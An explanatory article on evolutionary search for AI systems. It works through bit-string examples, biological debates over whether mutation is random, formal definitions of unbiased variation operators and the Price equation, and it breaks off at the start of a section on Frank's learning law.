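# Independence of variation from selection in evolutionary search for AI systems

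## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search improves designs by trial and error. A program makes altered copies of existing designs, measures how well each copy does, keeps the better ones and then alters those in turn. Engineers use it where they can measure how good a design is but cannot work out the best one directly. In AI, the design may be the weights of a neural network (the numbers that fix its behaviour), its training settings, its layout, or the source code of a program. The method is modelled on Darwin's theory of natural selection. Biologists also hold that mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, but it is far from obvious that the same is true of every system modelled on evolution.

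Evolutionary search dates from the 1950s. According to Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing*, researchers in the United States and Germany built three separate versions in the 1960s, and people didn't come to regard these as dialects of one technique until the early 1990s. Evolutionary search is now used in industry. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system of the same name, which evolves computer programs, is regularly used to design Google's AI chips and has cut excess writes to storage in one of the company's databases by 20%.

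### The loop

Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describes the procedure. The program begins with a population of candidate solutions, usually drawn at random. An evaluator scores each candidate. A selection rule uses the scores to pick some candidates as parents, and a variation operator turns the parents into new candidates, called offspring. The program then returns to the evaluation step and repeats the cycle until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

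The selected score is the number that the selection rule uses. Most of the literature calls it "fitness", which can mislead readers who know some biology because, as Altenberg points out, population geneticists use that word for an expected number of offspring. In evolutionary search, the score is computed first and the number of offspring depends on it. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the evaluator will measure.

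A variation operator that works on one parent is called a mutation. It might flip a bit in a binary string or, if the candidate is a list of real numbers, add random noise with an average of zero. Recombination, also called crossover, mixes two parents, for example by joining the first half of one string to the second half of another. Both operators involve chance, but selection doesn't have to, because a program can rank the candidates and discard the lowest. Many programs instead hold small tournaments, in which they draw a few candidates at random and select the best of those. This gives weaker candidates some chance of becoming parents. If only the very best reproduced, the population could soon consist of near-copies of one solution that is better than similar solutions but worse than a more distant one that the search never reaches.

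### Two generations by hand

Theorists often study these algorithms on OneMax, a trivial problem in which a bit string's score is its number of ones and the goal is to find the string with the highest score. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) pairs OneMax with a standard mutation operator, which copies the parent and then flips each bit independently with the same small probability.

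Take strings of eight bits and a flipping probability of one in eight, so that a child differs from its parent in one place on average. Keep a population of three. In each generation every string has one child, and the best three of the resulting six go on to the next. One possible run looks like this:

| Generation | Parent | Score | Place flipped | Child | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001000 | 2 | 2nd | 00001000 | 1 |
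| 1 | 10110010 | 4 | 6th | 10110110 | 5 |
| 1 | 00101100 | 3 | 3rd | 00001100 | 2 |
| 2 | 10110110 | 5 | 2nd | 11110110 | 6 |
| 2 | 10110010 | 4 | none | 10110010 | 4 |
| 2 | 00101100 | 3 | 5th | 00100100 | 2 |

The three starting strings average 3 ones. The survivors of the first generation are 10110110, 10110010 and 00101100, with scores of 5, 4 and 3. The survivors of the second generation are 11110110, 10110110 and 10110010, with scores of 6, 5 and 4. The average score therefore rises from 3 to 4 to 5.

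Only two of the six children scored higher than their parents, though. Three scored lower, and one was an exact copy, as happens to about a third of children at this mutation rate. Across all six children, mutation lowered the total score by one point, so all of the population's gain came from discarding strings. Discarding strings also reduced variety. All three final survivors descend from the second starting string, and the other two lines are gone.

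A different survival rule would have changed the outcome, even with the same mutations. If the three children had replaced their parents in the first generation, the average would have dropped from 3 to 2.67, and selection would have had to act through the choice of parents instead. Antipov and colleagues compare two survival rules in the smallest setting, a single parent with several children per round. Under the "plus" rule, the best child replaces the parent only if it scores at least as well, while under the "comma" rule it always replaces the parent. With enough children, the two rules behave almost alike, because at least one child is very likely to be an exact copy of the parent, so the comma rule rarely lowers the score.

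### Genotype and phenotype

In OneMax the evaluator scores the string itself. Usually, the variation operator alters a stored description, called the genotype, and the evaluator scores the phenotype, which is the result of building or running that description. In an example from Eiben and Smith's textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, the genotype 10010 is binary for the number 18, which is the phenotype. If the task is to find a number with a large square, its score is 324.

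This step complicates any claim that variation "favours nothing". Suppose that a mutation flips exactly one bit of 10010, which encodes 18, and that each bit is equally likely to flip. The possible children are 2, 26, 22, 16 and 19. Their average is 17, one less than the parent, but their scores, which are the squares of these numbers, average about 356, or 32 more than the parent's. The operator treats every position alike and uses no information about the task, yet it lowers the number on average and raises the score on average. The direction of such an operator's bias therefore depends on the scale of measurement.

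What the genotype consists of varies from system to system:

- When researchers evolve the controller of a robot or a simulated agent, the genotype is the controller's parameters and the phenotype is the way the agent acts, as *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) puts it.
- Population-based training varies training settings, such as the size of the steps in which a network adjusts its weights, while a group of networks is still learning.
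- Neural architecture search varies the design of the network, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect.
- AlphaEvolve and its relatives vary program text, with a language model writing the variants.

Several steps can separate a genotype from its score. In most of the AlphaEvolve experiments reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each program in the population was itself a search method. The evaluator ran the program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to look for a mathematical object such as a dense packing of shapes, and scored it by the best object it found. Very different programs can find the same object, in which case they get the same score.

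### The selected score and the intended goal

The intended goal is what the designers want, which can differ from what the evaluator measures. In OneMax the two are the same by definition, but a faulty evaluator can still make them differ. Antipov and colleagues study an evaluator that sometimes flips bits before counting them, so that selection acts on a misreading of the string. They have the program rescore the current string in every round, because a parent with one luckily high score could otherwise stay in place for a long time while good children appeared worse.

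On real tasks, the gap depends mostly on what the designers chose to measure. One such measure is the speed of a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or similar chip. Kernels suit evolutionary search because they are easy to time. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the AlphaEvolve system sped up one kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, and that training time fell by 1%. Together, the two figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

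Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, put the relation in a formula:

$$\text{end-to-end gain} = \sum_i s_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is operation $i$'s share of the total running time, and $\sigma_i$ is its kernel's speedup factor. If an operation takes up 3% of the running time, making its kernel 1.235 times as fast cuts the total running time by about 0.6%. A benchmark that times kernels one by one measures $\sigma$ but not $s$. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven real workloads, the share of running time that newly written kernels could plausibly improve ranged from 8.9% for a 70-billion-parameter language model to 58.2% for a recommendation system.

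Shrinkage of this kind doesn't mislead selection by rank if every candidate's gain shrinks in the same proportion, because the ranking stays the same. A score does more damage when it puts candidates in the wrong order. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found both shrinkage and reordering in tests of five AI agents that write kernels. In isolated tests, four of the agents produced kernels that ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in production use, but the best overall speedup inside complete models was 1.25. When an agent's winning kernels were installed in a model without changes, they ran correctly in 22 of 110 attempts. The agent Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level of the isolated tests, but KDA's overall score inside the models was three times as high, mainly because its kernels could be made to work in all eleven models and Claude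 Code's in only six.

None of these agents used evolutionary search, which Oliaro and colleagues left out partly because of its cost. The reversal is also between agents, not between kernels in one population. The result is still relevant to evolutionary search because a selection rule that ranks candidates by their speed in isolation would have the same limitation.

Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, evolved programs that retrieve documents and use a language model to rank them by relevance. When the score counted only ranking quality, the evolved programs used about 72,000 tokens per query (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Extra calls to the model could raise the score, and the tokens they used did not count against it. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the score, the evolved programs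 used about 12,700 tokens per query, but their ranking quality was 0.305 rather than 0.346, on a scale that runs to 1. The token count was a proxy (a measured quantity that stands in for the intended goal) for the cost and delay of serving each query. It is a steadier measure than running time, which depends on what else the machines are doing.

### Two questions

The new score could have led to cheaper programs in two ways. Selection may have discarded the expensive ones, or the language model, whose input included earlier programs' scores, may have written cheaper ones to begin with. The first of two questions about any evolutionary search is therefore whether the variation depends on what the search selects for.

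In the bit-string example, mutation does not depend on what the evaluator rewards. If the evaluator counted zeros instead of ones, the program would flip the bits of a given parent with the same probabilities, and only the choice of survivors would differ. Eiben and Smith treat this independence as the normal case in their chapter. They write that mutation should cause a "random, unbiased change", and that an operator with built-in knowledge of the problem might be better called something else. By that standard, much of what people now call mutation hardly qualifies. For example, Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's mutations as intelligent modifications that draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the human user.

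Selection can direct a population even when variation does not depend on the score. The population of bit strings moved steadily toward more ones although mutation had no preference for ones, and it would have moved just as readily toward zeros if the evaluator had rewarded them. Designers whose score only partly measures what they want therefore need to know how far selection alone can raise the score while moving the population away from their goal.

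## What it means for chance to be independent of need

The idea that variations arise regardless of need predates genetics. Darwin called the variations that natural selection works on "accidental" or "spontaneous". The founders of the Modern Synthesis, which joined Darwin's theory to genetics between the 1930s and the 1950s, restated the idea for mutations. *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* (Merlin, 2010) collects their statements. Theodosius Dobzhansky called mutation "a random process with respect to the adaptive needs of the species". Julian Huxley wrote that the direction of mutations seems unrelated to what the organism needs. George Gaylord Simpson gave the example of heat, which can cause mutations, but these have no particular tendency to help the organism tolerate heat. All of them were rejecting the view, associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that organisms respond to their circumstances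 with useful changes and pass these on.

In *Chance and Necessity*, the biologist Jacques Monod (1972) distinguished the chance in a game of dice from the chance in a coincidence. The outcome of a dice game is uncertain only because nobody can control the throw precisely enough. As an example of a coincidence, Monod described a Dr Brown who is walking to an emergency call when Jones, a carpenter repairing a roof, drops a hammer that kills the doctor. Each chain of events may be fully determined, but neither has anything to do with the other. Mutation is a matter of chance in this second sense, because whatever causes a copying error in DNA has nothing to do with what the altered protein will then do in the cell. Monod believed that mutations are also unpredictable for reasons of quantum physics, but argued that they would remain a matter of chance even if physics turned out to be deterministic.

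That last point matters for computer programs, whose "random" numbers usually come from a deterministic formula. Anyone who knew the formula and its starting value could predict every bit flip in a run of OneMax. The flips would still be chance in Monod's sense, because the formula does not use how the evaluator scores strings.

### The fluctuation test

In the 1930s biologists widely assumed that mutation was independent of need, but had no experimental evidence for it. Bacteria looked like a counterexample. If a researcher mixes about a billion bacteria with a virus that attacks them, nearly all die, but a few survive and grow into colonies that resist that virus and usually no other. Either contact with the virus had made a few cells resistant, or a few were already resistant before it. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus.

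Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance*, realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures. Their experiment went as follows:

1. Grow many small, separate cultures of bacteria without any virus.
2. Spread each culture on a plate that contains the virus.
3. Count the resistant colonies on each plate.
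4. Compare the variance of the counts (the average squared distance from their mean) with the mean itself.

If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact. The counts of resistant cells should then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. If resistance arises by mutation during growth, the count depends heavily on when each mutation occurs, because a mutant passes its resistance on to all its descendants. A mutant that appears with eight doublings to go leaves 256 resistant cells, while one that appears with two to go leaves four. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant cells, and an occasional "jackpot" culture should contain hundreds, making the variance far larger than the mean.

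Robert Robbins works through a small example in the introduction to a 2001 reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper. Of 64 bacteria, 12 are resistant, and these belong to two families. If someone mixes all 64 and splits them into eight groups, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant cells. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 1.25. If relatives stay together, the counts are 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

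As a control, the experiment included a version of the mixed case, with ten samples taken from one large culture. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) report in *Historical Highlight* that the variances in three such controls were 3.8, 15 and 27, whereas those for separate cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the resistance had arisen independently of the virus.

Luria and Delbrück wrote of their result that "it remains to be seen whether or not this is the general rule". They had tested one strain against one virus, and the strain was a fortunate choice. About half of bacteria have a CRISPR system, a form of immunity that can store pieces of an invading virus's DNA and pass them on. Greenspan and Kukan note that the 1943 strain had no working system of this kind, and that the results would have been less clear-cut if it had. The test also rules out induction only as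 the whole explanation, not as a contribution. If most resistance came from early mutations and the virus induced a little more, the jackpots would still appear and the variance would still be far above the mean. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the test doesn't rule out Lamarckian evolution.

In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues repeated the test and suggested that bacteria could direct their mutations towards what they needed. The debate lasted through the 1990s. Merlin finds that supporters of directed mutation never demonstrated it convincingly, and Wagner (2012), in *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, holds that better data resolved the challenge.

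The fluctuation test establishes when variants arise, which is of little help with a search algorithm. An evolutionary program always creates its candidates before the evaluator scores them, even when a language model writes them to score well.

### What "random" cannot mean

Biologists call mutations random even though some are more probable than others. Some sites in DNA mutate at least ten times as often as others. Transitions, which are swaps between chemically similar DNA letters, are typically twice as frequent as transversions, which are all the other swaps, although there are half as many kinds of transition. Harmful mutations are also more likely than beneficial ones, because a haphazard change to a complicated system is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Wagner concludes that "random" has a definite meaning only relative to a stated expectation, and that the expectation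 changes as biologists learn more.

Merlin also shows that mutation can be independent of need even when it is correlated with benefit, for reasons that the founders of the Modern Synthesis already accepted. A sudden change of temperature can raise an organism's mutation rate at a time when the population may badly need new variants. Mutation and need then rise together, even though the mutations are not aimed at meeting the need.

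Merlin therefore proposes a weaker requirement. Let $P(m \mid e)$ be the probability of a mutation $m$ in an environment $e$ where it is beneficial. The mutation is "directed" only if both of these hold:

$$P(m \mid e) > P(m \mid e') \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(m \mid e) > P(m' \mid e)$$

Here $e'$ is an environment in which $m$ is harmful or neutral, and $m'$ is any other mutation that is harmful or neutral in $e$. Merlin requires the second difference to be clear. A mutation that fails either condition is a matter of "evolutionary chance".

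Merlin disputes a 2005 argument by Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb. They pointed to bacteria that cannot make leucine, a nutrient, because one of their genes is broken. When leucine runs out, the mutation rate rises in the stretch of DNA that contains the broken gene, and one of the possible mutations repairs it. Jablonka and Lamb concluded that such mutations occur when and where the organism needs them, and that evolutionary theory should make room for a Lamarckian process. On Merlin's simpler explanation, starvation makes the cell switch on its leucine genes, which opens up the DNA there and makes it more prone to mutations of every kind. The repair is more probable under starvation, which meets the first condition, but the process fails the second because it has no tendency to produce the repair rather than useless or harmful changes.

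The second condition is very demanding, though. If a process made each mutation a hundred times as likely whenever it was useful, Merlin's definition would still class the results as chance as long as harmful mutations remained more common. Likewise, a variation operator designed to raise the score would count as undirected if it usually failed. The first condition, which compares the same variant in two environments, is closer to what one wants to know about a search algorithm.

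Razeto-Barry and Vecchi (2013), in *Mutational Lamarckism and the Modern Synthesis view of mutational randomness*, argue that definitions based on correlation or on plain independence, Merlin's among them, are all deficient. They propose conditional independence, which relates three things instead of two. $A$ is independent of $B$ given $C$ if, for someone who already knows $C$, learning $B$ does not change the probability of $A$:

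$$P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose a laboratory has 100 warm flasks of bacteria and 100 cool ones. A mutation that protects against an antibiotic occurs in four cells per million in the warm flasks and one per million in the cool ones, whether or not the antibiotic is present. Given the temperature, the mutation is therefore independent of its usefulness. But the antibiotic is present in 50 of the warm flasks and only 10 of the cool ones, so across all 200 flasks the mutation occurs in 3.5 cells per million where it is useful and about 2.1 per million where it isn't, which looks like directed mutation.

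Whether a mutation appears directed depends on which variables $C$ includes. Without temperature in $C$, the mutation seems directed when it isn't. Conversely, if the bacteria had a sensor that detected the antibiotic and triggered the mutation, the mutation would clearly be directed, but an analysis that included the sensor's state in $C$ would find no dependence.

### The dispute over *Arabidopsis*

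Biologists who disagree about whether mutation is random sometimes mean different things by "random". In *On Mutational "Randomness"*, Monroe distinguishes the broad claim that mutations occur independently of their consequences from the narrow claim that a mutation is no more likely to occur in the environments where it would help. The largest recent dispute is about the broad claim.

In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) counted new mutations in a small flowering plant. Much of their data came from lines that researchers had bred for many generations from single, randomly chosen seeds, which gave natural selection little opportunity to remove harmful mutations. Mutations were 58% less frequent within genes than in the DNA nearby, and essential genes showed a 37% reduction. They compared the result to loaded dice that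 seldom land on low numbers. They proposed that H3K4me1, a chemical tag common on important genes, marks DNA where repair works better.

In *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) objected that most of the mutations weren't real. Only 160 of 4,322 passed a conventional quality filter. More than half of the rejected ones lay within five letters of a run of As or Ts, where sequencing machines tend to misread a letter as a copy of its neighbour. A simulation of only these errors produced almost the same dip around genes, and in the filtered data essential genes showed no significant difference. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) had already questioned the supporting evidence from wild plants, which ordinary selection against harmful mutations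 could in principle explain.

In a published reply, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) conceded that they had overlooked some sources of error, and in an *Author Correction* (2023) they reported that they had processed one dataset wrongly. They maintained that misreadings next to repeated letters could account for at most 12% of their single-letter mutations. They also reanalysed more than 10,000 mutations that plants had passed on to their offspring, which are more reliable data, and found the reduction again in nearly every dataset, with the notable exception of plants that lacked MSH2, a DNA repair protein.

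This makes a real reduction within genes likely, though its cause and generality are less clear. Meyer and Schmitz (2026), in *Mutational consequences of perturbing DNA repair and chromatin state in Arabidopsis*, studied plants with different repair pathways disabled and found that only one pathway was more efficient in genes than in comparable DNA outside them. That pathway was not the one that uses MSH2. In humans, Barroso and Ragsdale (2026), in *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, find higher predicted mutation rates in protein-coding genes than in neutral DNA, the reverse of the pattern in Arabidopsis. They warn that estimates of mutation rates and of selection can bias each other.

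If Monroe and colleagues are right, the broad claim is false, but the narrow one may still be true. A repair protein that follows a chemical tag will protect a tagged gene even in an environment where a change to that gene would help. But the tags can vary with the environment, and Monroe writes that the experiments needed to test the narrow claim haven't been done.

### Four properties of a variation operator

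Independence is easier to examine in a search algorithm, because someone wrote the variation operator and anyone can run it again. Let $V_f(y \mid x, s)$ be the probability that the operator produces child $y$ from parent $x$ when the search is in state $s$ and selects on score $f$. The state includes, for example, the current mutation rate and any model the program has trained. "Random" or "unbiased" could refer to at least four properties.

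Variation is objective-independent if replacing the score $f$ with any other score $g$ leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$V_f(y \mid x, s) = V_g(y \mid x, s)$$

An operator is symmetric if it treats all positions and values alike. For bit strings, this means that the probabilities survive any relabelling $\pi$ that reorders the positions or swaps the roles of 0 and 1 at some of them:

$$V_f(\pi y \mid \pi x, s) = V_f(y \mid x, s)$$

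Theorists call such operators "unbiased" and prove theorems about them from a fuller definition. Variation is zero-mean if, on some stated scale $\phi$, children equal their parent on average:

$$\sum_y V_f(y \mid x, s)\,\phi(y) = \phi(x)$$

The fourth property, being uncorrelated with benefit, needs a reference set $N$ of $k$ possible variants, which includes every child that the operator can produce. The benefit of a variant is its gain in score, $b(y) = f(y) - f(x)$. Variation is uncorrelated with benefit if

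$$\sum_{y \in N} V_f(y \mid x, s)\,b(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N} b(y)$$

The left side is the average gain among the operator's children, and the right side is what that average would be if all $k$ variants were equally likely. When the left side is larger, the operator tends to produce the better variants.

Variation can be uncorrelated with benefit even if its average gain isn't zero. In OneMax, flipping one randomly chosen bit in an eight-bit string with seven ones lowers the score by 0.75 on average, because seven of the eight possible flips are harmful. But all eight flips are equally likely, so the variation is uncorrelated with benefit relative to the eight children they produce.

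None of the first three properties implies the fourth, as these small examples show. In each, the reference set is the set of possible children.

| Property | Parent | Children and their probabilities | Score | Average gain if equally likely | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-independent | 00 | 10 (0.9), 01 (0.1) | First bit | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Symmetric | 11 | 01 (0.4), 10 (0.4), 00 (0.2) | Number of ones | −1.33 | −1.2 |
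| Zero-mean | A number $x$ | $x+2$ (1/3), $x-1$ (2/3) | The number itself | 0.5 | 0 |

The first operator has a fixed bias toward flipping the first bit, and the score happens to reward that bit. If the score rewarded the second bit instead, the same bias would hurt. The second operator flips one bit more often than it flips both, which helps when the parent is already the best string but would hurt if the parent were 00. The third operator is half as likely to produce the improvement as the setback.

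All three properties together do not guarantee independence. Let the candidate be a number, and let mutation change it by −3, −1, +1 or +3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. This operator ignores the score, treats up and down alike and leaves the number unchanged on average. Now let the score be closeness to a target one unit above the parent. The four changes then alter the score by −3, −1, +1 and −1. The average would be −1 if the changes were equally likely, but it is −0.4 under this operator, because the operator favours short steps and short steps are better on average this close to the target. If the target were three units above the parent, the correlation between a change's probability and its effect on the score would be zero.

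In living bacteria, too, a mutation bias can be correlated with benefit even when it has nothing to do with what the bacteria need. About 54% of single-letter mutations in *E. coli* are transitions, when equal odds would give about 33%. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains that ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that favoured the normally rare types had access to more beneficial mutations, while exaggerating the natural bias cut the supply by as much as a factor of ten. This is probably because evolution had already used up many of the beneficial mutations of the common type.

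### The objective-swap test

A correlation between variation and benefit doesn't show whether an operator is responding to the score. The objective-swap test checks this directly. The tester keeps the parents and the state of the search fixed, replaces the score used for selection with a different one, and checks whether the distribution of offspring changes. For a simple program, it is enough to run the operator from the same random seed, once with each score, and compare the children. If the operator has some other source of randomness, the tester needs many children under each score.

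The test applies conditional independence, with the parents and the state as $C$. Because the tester changes the score deliberately, no common cause can make usefulness and mutation go together, as one did in the warm flasks. But the tester must still choose what to hold fixed, and that choice can reverse the answer.

*An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution* (Vasylenko and Livnat, 2026) gives a good example. The model's genomes are bit strings that propose solutions to a logic puzzle, and a genome's score is the fraction of the puzzle's conditions it satisfies. In each generation, the highest-scoring genomes survive, for example the top half. The program trains a small neural network on the survivors to learn which bits tend to occur together, then uses the network to generate the whole next generation.

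Vasylenko and Livnat argue that this variation is neither random nor Lamarckian, because new genomes depend on information extracted from earlier ones, but the network that produces them has no access to the scoring function. They offer the model as a proof that such a third option is coherent, in support of a theory that genomes accumulate information that influences later mutations. They don't suggest that cells contain anything like this network. They cite measurements of two human mutations as biological evidence. One is the sickle-cell mutation, which protects against malaria and arose anew more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans.

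Whether the network passes the objective-swap test depends on how the tester sets it up:

| Held fixed when the score changes | Children of a bit-flipping operator | Genomes from the network |
|---|---|---|
| All the survivors | Same distribution | Same distribution |
| One survivor, while the new score picks the others | Same distribution for that survivor's children | Different distribution |
| Only the starting population | Different distribution | Different distribution |

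If all the survivors are fixed, the network trains on the same data whatever the score, so the variation is objective-independent by the formula above. If only one survivor is fixed, bit flipping is still objective-independent because it acts on that survivor in the same way. The network is not, because changing the score can change the other survivors it trains on, and therefore the genomes it generates. If only the starting population is fixed, even bit flipping is not objective-independent, because changing the score can change which parents produce the children.

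The test can miss an operator's dependence on the score if it holds too much fixed. For example, an operator might flip more bits when the parent's score is low. If the tester changes the evaluator but leaves the old score stored with the parent, the operator will behave exactly as before. A language model would also appear unaffected if the tester left the old goal and scores in its instructions. To detect whether the operator responds to the current score, the tester has to update everything that conveys that score to the operator, while keeping the parents and whatever the program has learned from earlier generations the same. To find out whether past selection has shaped the variation, the tester has to rerun the earlier generations under the new score and present the same parent to the resulting operator.

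## How selection gives direction to undirected variation

A population of bit strings can gain ones even though its mutations do not depend on the score. Biologists work out how much of such a change comes from selection and how much from variation using an equation that George Price published in 1970. It applies to any two populations linked by descent, including successive generations of programs.

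### The Price equation

Suppose that a share $q_i$ of a population is of type $i$, with the value $z_i$ for some trait, such as the number of ones in a string. Let $w_i$ be the type's relative fitness, meaning its number of descendants per member divided by the population's average, so that $w$ averages 1. A share $q_i w_i$ of the next generation then descends from type $i$. If those descendants have an average trait value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$, the population's mean changes by

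$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i q_i (w_i - 1) z_i + \sum_i q_i w_i\,\Delta z_i$$

Because $w$ averages 1, the first sum on the right is the covariance of $w$ and $z$. The second is an average of $w\,\Delta z$. This gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first part, the selection term, is positive when members with high values of the trait leave more descendants. The second, the transmission term, is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. Fitness here has its biological meaning, the number of descendants, and is not the score used for selection.

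Suppose a population has four equally common types with trait values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The parents' mean trait value is 1.5. Weighted by fitness, the mean is (0 + 0.8 + 2.4 + 4.8)/4 = 2, so selection adds 0.5. If mutation moves each offspring's trait value one unit up or down with equal probability, the transmission term is zero on average. If mutation instead raises every offspring's value by 0.1, the transmission term is 0.1.

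| Variation | Fitnesses | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down with equal probability | Original | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Constant push of +0.1 | Original | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Constant push of +0.1 | Reversed | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

In the first row, the whole gain comes from unequal copying, as it does whenever blind variation leads to a directed result. In the last row, low values leave the most descendants, but variation still pushes the trait up by 0.1. A nonzero transmission term therefore shows that variation has a direction, not that it depends on the objective. An operator that always adds 0.1 would produce the same figure as a language model instructed to raise the trait. Distinguishing them requires the objective-swap test, which would reverse the language model's push but leave the fixed operator's unchanged.

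The equation is true by definition, and some biologists think this makes it worthless. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, recounts that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the secret of success is to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank had earlier called the equation a mathematical tautology himself, but he replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. The equation isn't a model of any particular population, and it can't predict evolution over many generations without further assumptions about fitness and inheritance.

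### Two traps in the transmission term

The transmission term can change even when the operator does not. Suppose the trait is the number of ones in a three-bit string, the population has equal numbers of strings with 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones, and mutation flips one randomly chosen bit. A string with no ones must gain one, and a string with three must lose one. On average, the count rises by a third in strings with a single one and falls by a third in strings with two. These changes cancel out over the whole population.

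With the original fitnesses, however, most offspring come from strings with many ones, so the transmission term is −0.33. With the fitnesses reversed, it is +0.33. Yet this operator, like the earlier bit-flipping ones, is objective-independent. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, separates the two effects for the case in which the trait is fitness itself. The same split works for any trait:

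$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \mathrm{E}(\Delta z) + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta z)$$

The first part is the average change the operator makes across the parents, without weighting them by number of offspring, and it is zero for the three-bit strings. The second part depends on whether the parents with the most offspring are also those whose offspring change most, and it accounts for all of the ±0.33.

The terms of the Price equation also depend on when descendants are counted. In the first generation of the hand-worked OneMax run, parents scoring 2, 4 and 3 gave way to survivors scoring 5, 4 and 3. The string scoring 4 had two descendants, its child and itself, the string scoring 3 had one, and the string scoring 2 had none. The Price equation then gives a selection term of 0.67 and a transmission term of 0.33. The three mutations lowered scores by one point in total. The transmission term is positive,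 as if they had raised scores, only because the count comes after the program has discarded the worst children.

Applying the equation in two steps solves this. Between the three parents and all six candidates, selection contributes nothing and transmission contributes −0.17. Between the six candidates and the three survivors, selection contributes +1.17. Measuring a variation operator's bias therefore requires recording the offspring that the search rejects, because a log of only the survivors will make almost any operator look biased toward higher scores.

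### Repeated rounds

In the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that selection changes the starting points for later mutations by making some variants common. If an eye is one mutation away from genetic background X and many mutations away from background W, then spreading X makes the eye much more likely to arise. Godfrey-Smith disagrees with the botanist Hugo de Vries, who called natural selection "only a sieve" because it can sort only what mutation has already produced.

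If mutation flips each bit of an eight-bit string with a probability of one in eight, a string with four ones has about one chance in 7,000 of producing a child with eight. A string with seven ones has about one chance in 20, which is 343 times as high. Once selection has filled the population with strings that have seven ones, the string with eight is likely to appear soon, although mutation still flips each bit with the same probability.

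Repeated selection doesn't always lead to the highest score, even when mutation is symmetric. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term is a variance, which can't be negative. With perfect copying and unchanging fitness values, mean fitness can therefore never fall, a result that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how mutation alters this. Take a bell-shaped fitness peak of height $f_{\max}$ and width $s$ in $d$ dimensions, and let mutations have a typical size of $\sigma$ in each. The long-run growth rate of a population on that peak is

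$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\sqrt{1 + r^2} - r\right)^{d}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma}{2s}$$

Suppose a search space has ten dimensions and two distant peaks. One has a height of 1 and is ten times as wide as a typical mutation, and the other has a height of 2 but is only three times as wide. The populations on them grow at rates of about 0.61 and 0.38, so the one on the lower peak eventually dominates. Parents on the high peak have more offspring, but mutation moves too many of them off it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

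Harris then considers AI systems that design their own successors. People control fitness by deciding which systems receive computing resources, but they do not control which successors the systems propose. Variation in this model is strongly directed, and fitness need not rise. In the simplest case, each system proposes a single successor that is worse than itself. The lineage then declines under any selection rule, because there are no alternatives to select.

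### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the equation in a form that also covers the standard ways of training a neural network:

$$\Delta\bar{\boldsymbol\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol\xi$$

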